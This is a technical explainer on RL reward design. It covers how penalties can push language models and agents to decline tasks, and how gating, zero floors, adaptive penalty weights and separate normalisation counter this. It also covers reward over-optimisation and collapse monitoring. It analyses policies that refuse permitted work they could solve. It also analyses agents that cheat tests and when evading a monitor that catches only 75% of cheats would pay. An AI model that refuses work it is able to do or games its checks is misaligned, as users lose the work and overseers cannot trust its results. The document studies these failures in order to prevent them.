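A potential-based shaping term can help when an algorithm learns from each step separately. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such algorithms, the term has the same effect as starting with better estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the best score still achievable from each state. The gains may be small in complex tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal improvement in learning speed, although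 the results depended much less on the scale of the potential-based terms than on the scale of ordinary ones.

Penalties for length, errors and cheating therefore have to change how policies rank, but the developer has to make sure that giving up doesn't rank above trying. Some repairs avoid this conflict. Training a model to report its confidence removes refusal as an option, and GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags an attempt. The following designs keep the penalty but change how it enters the score.

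### Applying secondary terms only after success

Let $c$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $C$ be the average penalty for length, style and similar matters. Ordinarily an attempt averages $p-C$. If the penalty applies only to successes, the reward and its average are

$$R=c\,(1-C),\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p\,(1-C)$$

As long as $C$ is below 1, this average is positive at any success rate above zero. On a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.3 gives an average of −0.2 points per attempt if it always applies and +0.07 if it applies only after success. A fallback worth 0 is better than attempting the task only in the first case. Applying the penalty only after success is often called gating. The correct-only length rewards described earlier, including the adaptive one, use this design.

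*GDPO* tested gating on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A right answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. In the gated version, only right answers could earn the second point. The table gives results on AIME 2024, with two ways of computing advantages:

| Training | Who can earn the length point | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
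| GRPO | Any response | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Any response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Right answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without gating, a brief wrong answer earned as much as a long right one. A smaller model's length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while its accuracy fell. Gating largely prevented the early drop in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit was less general than the table suggests. With GRPO, gating raised accuracy on only one of five tests, AIME, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point on three of the others.

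Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward was a poor substitute. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. This may be because, with a weight of $w$, a long attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns a higher average reward than a short guess that succeeds with probability $q$ only if $p-q>w$. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning would have to raise the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

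With gating, the condition becomes $p>q(1+w)$. A guess that is never right earns nothing, but a large enough weight can still favor a less accurate short answer. At a weight of 1, a short answer that is right 50% of the time scores more on average than a long one that is right 90% of the time.

#### Gating with partial credit

Verma used a softer gate for a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. The original reward summed terms for correctness, support from the retrieved documents, and efficient searching. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case long responses were the problem, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

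Verma then changed the reward to

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,A$$

where $F$ is the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. $A$ is the sum of all the other rewards and penalties, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as $F$ goes from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer earns 0 whatever its other qualities. Since $R=F\,[1+\sigma(F)A]$, a partly right answer scores above 0 unless the net penalty exceeds about 1.37, so it remains better than giving up under most combinations of penalties.

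Verma reports that the model no longer gained reward by getting worse. In a later comparison, training without the gate did not break down but gave worse results, so the gate may improve training without being necessary to prevent a breakdown. A smooth gate is useful because it gives partial credit, which lets training distinguish a nearly right answer from a hopeless one. Verma recommends it for keeping the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward.

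If the policy almost never succeeds, gating leaves training with almost nothing to reinforce. Verma suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Gating also removes every penalty from failed attempts. That is acceptable for length penalties, but not when a failed attempt can delete a user's files, so serious violations need a separate penalty that also applies to failed attempts.

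### A floor at zero

Another option is to subtract penalties from every response but never let the score fall below that of the fallback:

$$R=\max(0,\;B-P)$$

where $B$ is the score before penalties and $P$ is their sum. If declining earns 0, an attempt can never average less than declining, however many penalties the developer adds.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses this floor for a problem from the AIME 2025 competition. The correct answer, 117, scores 1, and the near miss 118 scores 0.6. Any other response gets partial credit for up to five milestones in the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. As mentioned earlier, the penalties are 0.3 for circular reasoning and 0.5 for a missing answer box.

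The floor also hides differences between responses. A response that reaches the first four milestones but has no answer box earns 0.35 points of partial credit, loses 0.5 and ends at 0, the same as a response that makes no progress. If every response in a group is at the floor, every advantage is zero, so training can't reinforce the one that nearly solved the problem. A response at the floor also loses no reward by breaking another rule.

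A developer can avoid this by multiplying the score by a penalty factor. If a missing answer box halved the score instead of subtracting 0.5, the response with four milestones would keep 0.175 points and one with a single milestone would keep 0.025. Both would still score above the fallback, in the same order.

A 7-billion-parameter model solved this problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for the milestones. But the experiment covers only this problem, whose solution the researchers knew, and it doesn't compare rewards with and without the floor.

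A model can settle for partial credit instead of solving the task. The paper warns that with equal credit for each milestone, a policy may stop after three because it has already earned a good score. Stopping would score better than continuing only if continuing put that credit at risk, for example by triggering the penalty for circular reasoning. To discourage stopping early, the researchers made later milestones worth more. Even so, one model first trained to avoid the correct answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 and never solved the problem. A response can earn exactly 0.6 by giving the near miss, or by reaching all five milestones without the right answer.

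### A penalty weight that adjusts to a limit

It is often easier to state a limit, such as an average of 4,000 tokens, than to choose the right penalty per token. The Lagrangian method finds the penalty during training. Let $J_r$ be the average task reward, $J_c$ the average cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. The policy maximises the expression on the left, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes by the rule on the right:

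$$J_r-\lambda(J_c-d),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(J_c-d)\big)$$

The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a rate set by $\eta$. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is often the most practical way to train a policy under a constraint. But the weight can rise so far that the penalty for attempting a hard task outweighs the reward.

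For example, suppose a policy solves a task 20% of the time, success earns 1, and each attempt incurs a penalty of 0.3, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. Declining earns 0, so attempting has a positive expected return only while $\lambda$ is below 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the penalty limit is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 1, the weight rises from 0 by 0.1 per update while the policy attempts everything, and reaches 0.7 after seven updates. Attempts then become rarer. The weight starts to fall only when the policy attempts fewer than two thirds of the tasks, and attempts keep declining until the weight is back below 0.67. By then, few attempts may be left to learn from.

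A limit of 0.3 would have avoided this. With a limit of 0.2, a policy that can't reduce the cost of an attempt has to decline a third of the tasks, even if $\lambda$ adjusts perfectly. A developer should therefore measure the cost of honest attempts at hard tasks before setting a limit.

#### Evidence from safe reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on this method comes from simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that $\lambda$ tends to oscillate and overshoot because the usual rule adds up past violations and responds late. They added terms that respond to the current violation and its trend, which damped the oscillation. They were mainly concerned that agents exceeded the limit before $\lambda$ caught up, but the same delay can keep a penalty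 high after the cost has fallen.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why solving for the best $\lambda$ at each update doesn't help. With the policy held fixed, the exact solution is 0 if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if the cost is even slightly above it. Adding a quadratic term, $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$, to the calculation gives a gradual response instead:

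$$\lambda=\beta\,(J_c-d)\quad\text{when }J_c>d$$

up to the maximum. With $\beta=2$, a cost 0.1 above the limit gives a penalty weight of 0.2. Yu and colleagues' full method also considers the costs of the highest-scoring attempts, so a penalty can begin before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents act on camera images, it achieved a higher average reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping within the cost limits. A cost limit therefore need not make an agent passive.

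The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) shows the risk of excessive caution. Lagrangian methods were generally the most effective at keeping agents safe, but robot arms trained with them struggled to earn reward. A different class of methods did well on both reward and safety. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two collapses caused by technical settings. In one navigation task, the reward fell to about zero when the researchers raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003. In another case, a network that predicted future costs gave a value of about −800, although the true cost had to be between 0 and 100. The policy was trained to minimise the predicted cost, so training pushed it towards cost reductions that were impossible. Preventing the network from predicting values below zero solved the problem.

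None of these experiments tested language models on hard problems, but they suggest capping $\lambda$. The cap should be low enough that attempting the hardest useful task still scores higher than declining it.

### Normalising each component separately

GRPO normally adds up all the rewards and penalties before dividing by their standard deviation, so the component that varies most dominates. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also notes that when two components move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and the division magnifies the small differences that remain. Suppose half of a group gives long right answers worth 1 point and the other half gives short wrong answers worth 1.01 points for brevity. The wrong answers then get an advantage of +1 and the right ones −1.

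The *GDPO* method normalises each component first and adds them afterwards:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$r_{k,i}$ is component $k$ of response $i$'s score, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that component's average and standard deviation within the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step rescales the sums over the batch of prompts. In the example above, the two components would cancel if they had equal weights, and a higher weight for correctness would favor the right answers.

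The weights make a large difference to whether a policy gives up. In an earlier example, four of eight rollouts attempted a problem with a 10% success rate, four declined, and each attempt carried a penalty of 0.005. GRPO favored declining, although attempting earned more reward. With separate normalisation, correctness contributes about +0.56 to the sum of the four attempts' advantages, and the penalty contributes −4 times its weight:

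| Method | Average sum for the four attempts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.1 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | −3.4 |
| Separate normalisation, penalty weight 0.1 | +0.2 |

Equal weights make the problem worse, because the penalty now counts fully even in groups with a success. Training favors attempting the task only if the penalty's weight is below about 0.14. Reducing the weight works here, unlike under GRPO, because the algorithm applies the weight after the division.

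Separate normalisation also had limits in the *GDPO* experiments. With GRPO, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model began to fall after about 400 steps, while with separate normalisation it kept rising. On AIME 2024, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with separate normalisation, so the method prevented most of the damage on this test but brought no gain. Both methods maximised the easier length reward first. When the researchers left out the final rescaling over the batch, training occasionally failed.

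Verma tried a similar method on the search agent, with five separately normalised components, but none of the four versions worked as well as the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlations between the components, which made their updates partly cancel. For example, a search that finds good evidence also tends to cost more. Correctness was also only one of the five components, and in the fourth version the others diluted it so much that the model learned nothing. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, which weakens the evidence against the method.

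### Adding and withdrawing penalties during training

A fixed list of penalties can't cover habits that appear only once training is under way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore let a language model update the list. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$R=R_{\text{model}}-0.5\,N$$

where $R_{\text{model}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, and $N$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the response.

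Every five training steps, a large language model checks 32 recent responses for repeated habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only for a habit that appears in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response for the penalized habits. The system withdraws a penalty when no response in a training step triggers it. Training subtracts the group's average from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.5 isn't rescaled.

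The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote replies to patients, and in creative writing, it wrote short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval and EQ-Bench:

| Task and training | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
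| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The system found 20 habits in the counselling task. At the end of training, replies showed more than four of these habits on average without the penalties, and fewer than two with the penalties.

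The researchers also used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new training examples for the counselling reward model. A policy trained on the new reward model alone still declined in quality, and Dynalize found mostly different habits in it. This is a good reason to update penalties during training instead of trying to list every fault in advance.

These penalties were also easy to avoid, since a counsellor can reply without saying "Okay". Baldo and colleagues don't report that either model gave up. The rule for withdrawing penalties would not protect a model from a penalty it can't avoid. If every honest attempt triggered such a penalty, it would stay on the list, and each further unavoidable penalty would subtract another 0.5 points. A safer version would limit the total deduction or withdraw penalties that still apply to most good responses after many steps. The method also needs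 a judge for every response, and the researchers tested it on only one task at a time.

### Redesigning a reward that favors giving up

Several of these designs can work together. For example, a coding agent might fix 15% of a set of hard bugs. A fix that passes the tests earns 1 point, and declining to attempt a bug earns 0. The developer subtracts an average of 0.2 points for length and 0.15 for failed commands from every full attempt. A monitor flags 80% of cheats and 2% of honest attempts, and each flag subtracts 2 points.

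A full attempt therefore averages

$$0.15-0.2-0.15-0.02\times2=-0.24$$

The break-even success rate is 39%, so training would push the agent to decline.

The redesign applies the length and command penalties only to successful fixes. The penalty for cheating can't depend on success, because a cheat passes the tests, so it still applies to every attempt. But a flag now cancels the reward and subtracts 0.3 points, instead of subtracting 2. An honest success scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.65 unless the monitor flags it, so a full attempt averages

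$$0.98\times0.15\times0.65-0.02\times0.3=+0.09$$

The table also includes a quick guess that fixes 2% of the bugs and a cheat that always passes the tests. Both are too short to incur the length or command penalties.

| Behaviour | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full attempt | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Quick guess | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating | −0.60 | −0.04 |

The highest-scoring option used to be declining and is now a full attempt. The break-even rate has fallen from 39% to about 1%, and cheating still scores less than doing nothing.

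The new reward should also work under group normalisation. When no attempt in a group succeeds and the monitor flags none, attempts and refusals all score 0, so training doesn't reinforce the refusals. In a group with four attempts and four refusals, the attempts' advantages add up to about +0.7 on average if every unflagged success scores 0.65.

Under this redesign, failed attempts can be long and full of failed commands without losing points, so training may cost more, and the developer may need a strict limit on the number of steps. The redesign also deters cheating by only a small margin. If the monitor caught only 75% of cheats, cheating would average +0.03 points, which is more than declining, and would beat an honest attempt on any bug the agent fixes less than about 5% of the time.

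## Over-optimisation and how to detect collapse during training

A developer can often calculate before training which behaviour a reward favours, as in the coding example above. But success rates and false alarms are hard to predict, so the developer also has to check during training whether a rising reward still means better work. Over-optimisation begins when the measured reward keeps rising but the intended performance stops improving.

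### How true quality peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which others had often noticed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise the score from one of these models, the proxy reward.

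The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh them. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold reward peaks at 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55, falls to 0.50 at 200 and returns to zero at about 403. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.08 would move the peak to a divergence of about 245.

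A similar formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, fits best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The formula was chosen using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise more. A KL anchor had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

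Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the gold reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

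*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits direct alignment methods, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

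$$\sqrt{\min(K,\log M)}$$

If the limit on divergence is loose enough, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Like the earlier experiments, these used a model as the standard of quality, so they don't measure how far that model's judgements differ from what people want.

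### Giving up without moving far

When a penalty makes a policy give up, the measured reward also improves, from below zero towards zero, while the number of solved tasks falls. But an excessive penalty can reduce the number of solved tasks from the first update, whereas the gold reward in the experiments above rose before it fell. More preference data wouldn't help, because the developer's own formula gives declining a higher score than trying, even if the program that checks the answers is perfect.

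A policy can also give up completely without moving far from its starting point. If it initially declines a share $q$ of tasks and training makes it always decline, without changing how it words its refusals, the KL divergence is

$$\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

This is about 2.1 for a policy that initially declined 12% of the time and 4.6 for one that declined 1% of the time. A limit of 55, the peak in the invented example, would permit either collapse. Gao and colleagues make the same point more generally: a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour with little divergence. A developer therefore can't rely on KL divergence alone to detect that a model is giving up.

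### Wrong rewards and stuck optimisers

A model can stop solving tasks because giving up earns more reward and training has correctly maximised that reward. It can also stop when solving the tasks would earn more, but training gets stuck at a policy that scores less than the best one.

| Case | What scores best under the stated reward | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case with 20% success and a penalty of 0.3 | Declining, unless the policy can improve | Reward |
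| Composer's needless questions | Asking instead of making a risky edit | Reward |
| Mountain Car | Reaching the top of the hill | Optimiser |
| Hard questions that silence easy ones | Answering the easy questions | Optimiser |
| Verma's four-token outputs | Repairing the software | Optimiser |

One way to tell the faults apart is to score a policy that does better on the task, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), with the same reward. If it scores higher than the collapsed policy, the optimiser has missed or abandoned a better policy. If it scores lower, the reward is probably at fault, though a still better policy might outscore the collapsed one. In the earlier example with a wrong-answer penalty of 3, the first checkpoint would average −2.2 points if it answered everything, so refusing scores higher. But a model that had learned to solve 80% of the problems would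 average 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so training that ends in refusal has missed a better policy. Scoring a stronger model's answers could reveal this.

Group normalisation causes a failure that fits neither description well. GRPO's rescaled advantages can push a model towards declining a task even when the stated reward is higher for attempting it. The optimiser then follows a different objective from the one the developer wrote. Comparing the average rewards for attempting and declining before normalisation would expose the problem.

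If the reward itself favours giving up, a better optimiser will only find that behaviour sooner, so the developer has to change the reward. If the optimiser is stuck, the developer can keep the reward and change the normalisation, the mix of tasks or, as in Mountain Car, how the policy explores. Reducing the penalty can help in either case, because it changes the reward and also means that early attempts lose less of it, so a developer can't tell from the recovery which fault was present.

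### Bonuses that stop an agent from finishing

Rewarding good habits too generously can also reduce success to zero. In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, two students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to direct the repair of Python programs. At each step it chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which stayed fixed during training, wrote the edits and tests. An episode could last up to 20 steps and earned 1 point only if the controller chose to stop when the program passed its tests.

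The students compared this plain reward with two others. One subtracted a small cost for tokens and test runs. The other added points for careful work: 0.02 for the first test run after each edit, 0.05 for each additional test the program passed, 0.05 for writing a valid new test and 0.10 if that test exposed a bug. It also deducted a few hundredths of a point for faults such as repeating an action or stopping without testing. The table gives averages over five training runs with each reward:

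| Reward | Pass rate on 29 new problems | 95% interval | Steps per episode | Steps on which it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.736 | 0.690 to 0.782 | 6.4 | 15% |
| With costs | 0.782 | 0.713 to 0.864 | 5.2 | 19% |
| With bonuses for checking | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.000 | 14.5 | 4% |

All five runs with bonuses ended at zero. Before collapsing, four of them had passed 80% to 90% of a smaller set of problems after about nine of the 62 updates. The controllers came to spend 31% of their steps running tests, compared with 8% for controllers trained with penalties. Stopping would have ended the bonuses, just as falling over ended the constant reward in the Hopper experiment. The students had already limited the testing bonus to the first run after each edit, but this did not prevent the collapse.

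The reward was partly at fault because it favored delay. But a controller could have repaired the program, collected bonuses until the last step and then stopped, earning the point for success as well. So the trained controllers probably missed the best policy even under this flawed reward.

The pass rate of zero may also exaggerate how much the controllers' behaviour had changed. During training, they stopped on 4% of steps and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, so roughly half of the episodes still ended because the controller chose to stop. The final test was deterministic, however, and a controller that always takes its most likely action would hardly ever take one with a probability near 4%.

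The modest penalties did no apparent harm. An attempt that used 2,500 tokens and five test runs would lose 0.15 points, so it would break even at a 15% success rate, and the controllers succeeded far more often than that. But the rise from 0.736 to 0.782 is only about one extra problem out of 29, and the intervals overlap. The language model also did slightly better without a controller, with a pass rate of 0.793 on a single call. This was a small student project with short training runs, so it illustrates how bonuses can backfire but can't show how often they do.

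### What to track during training

The pass rate on held-out problems exposed this collapse, and a total reward full of bonuses might not have. A developer should therefore record task success without any bonuses or penalties, along with several measurements that help to explain a change in it:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Task success on held-out problems | It falls while total reward rises |
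| Success by initial difficulty | Hard problems get worse while the average improves |
| Abstention rate | It rises on problems the starting model could solve |
| Response length | It falls together with accuracy |
| Invalid outputs, including discarded ones | They become more common, especially on hard tasks |
| Reward variance within groups | Total reward varies but task reward does not |

More abstention and shorter responses may be what the developer wanted from the penalties. To check whether the model has given up on questions it can answer, a developer can force it to answer them, as in the experiments on hard and easy questions. Accuracy on a harder test, such as OlympiadBench in the earlier length experiments, can show whether responses have become too short.

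The developer needs to measure the variance of the task reward and the total reward separately. If neither reward varies, the model may have solved the problem every time, failed every time in the same way, or refused every time, so the developer also has to read the responses.

Checks have to be frequent because collapse can take as few as ten updates, as it did in the experiments on hard and easy questions. They also need enough samples. If success on hard problems falls from 10% to 5%, the drop is only about twice its standard error when each measurement uses 200 rollouts, but nearly four times when each uses 800.

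#### How an average hides hard problems

Suppose half of the test problems are easy and half are hard. If success rises from 60% to 90% on the easy ones and falls from 10% to 0% on the hard ones, the average rises from 35% to 45%, even though the policy no longer solves any hard problem.

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a related pattern when training Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, on mathematics. The model's average score on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 rose during training. Noukhovitch grouped the questions by how well the model did before reinforcement learning. Questions were hard if all 32 attempts failed, and the rest were split into two equal groups with initial success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%. The easiest group improved greatly and accounted for most of the gain. At the end of training, the model still failed all 32 attempts on most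 of the hard questions.

Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect and proposes a training method, Never Give Up, to counter it. Hard problems can also stay unsolved because groups of identical failures produce no update, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that a penalty made the model give up. To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer would have to train the same model without it and compare the results on the hard problems.

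A model can also fail 32 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, it has a 52% chance of failing all 32 attempts. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), an untrained base model solved 28% of the problems on AMC23, a mathematics test, with one attempt at each, and all of them within 256 attempts. The paper also compares how early in training different methods produce a first correct answer to each hard problem. This measurement is useful when a reward includes penalties, because if first successes become rarer as the abstention rate rises, the policy may be abstaining on problems it could have learned to solve.

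### Finding the pressure behind giving up

Tracking abstention shows that a policy is giving up, but not which part of training is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a particular habit, more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Apollo Research mainly wants to find the causes of misaligned behaviour, but the framework should in principle also apply to giving up, because refusing a task is a trait with a measurable rate.

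A separate paper shows what such a measurement can look like. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express the change in a trait's average level $T$ after one update as

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

For refusals, $s$ is 1 if a response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If refusals rise from 50% to 51% of responses and their probabilities all rise by the same proportion, $\omega$ is 1.02 for each refusal and averages 0.98 for the other responses. The covariance of $s$ and $\omega$ is then 0.01, which equals the increase in the refusal rate. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its full form has another term for changes in a response's own score, which is zero here because a refusal remains a refusal.

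Soubki and colleagues tested the equation with GRPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. They measured how much an incorrect suggestion influenced the model, and the changes they estimated from the equation closely matched those they observed. In a simpler simulation, a trait that earned no reward became more common if it tended to occur with high-quality actions. Refusals could spread in the same way under a length penalty, which doesn't target refusals but favours them because they are short.

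The equation holds whatever caused the update, so a close match shows that the sampling worked but doesn't identify the cause. A developer can get closer to the cause by calculating how much each part of the reward contributes to the advantages. In the first section's example of ten rollouts, the task reward contributed +0.50 to the attempts' net advantage and the penalty contributed −0.75, so the penalty made training favor refusals. The same calculation works under GRPO if the developer divides both contributions by the standard deviation of the total reward.

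This explains the pressure from one prompt, but an update on hard questions can also increase refusals on easy ones. To measure that effect, the developer could copy the model, update the copy on only the hard questions and see how its refusal rate changes on the easy ones. A longer test is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, leaving out the suspected cause, much like the control run in the experiments on hard and easy questions.

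These tests are more reliable before the collapse is complete. If a policy attempts only 1% of tasks, 500 responses contain about five attempts, too few to tell which ones training is discouraging. A developer who saves checkpoints frequently can return to a point when attempts were still common.
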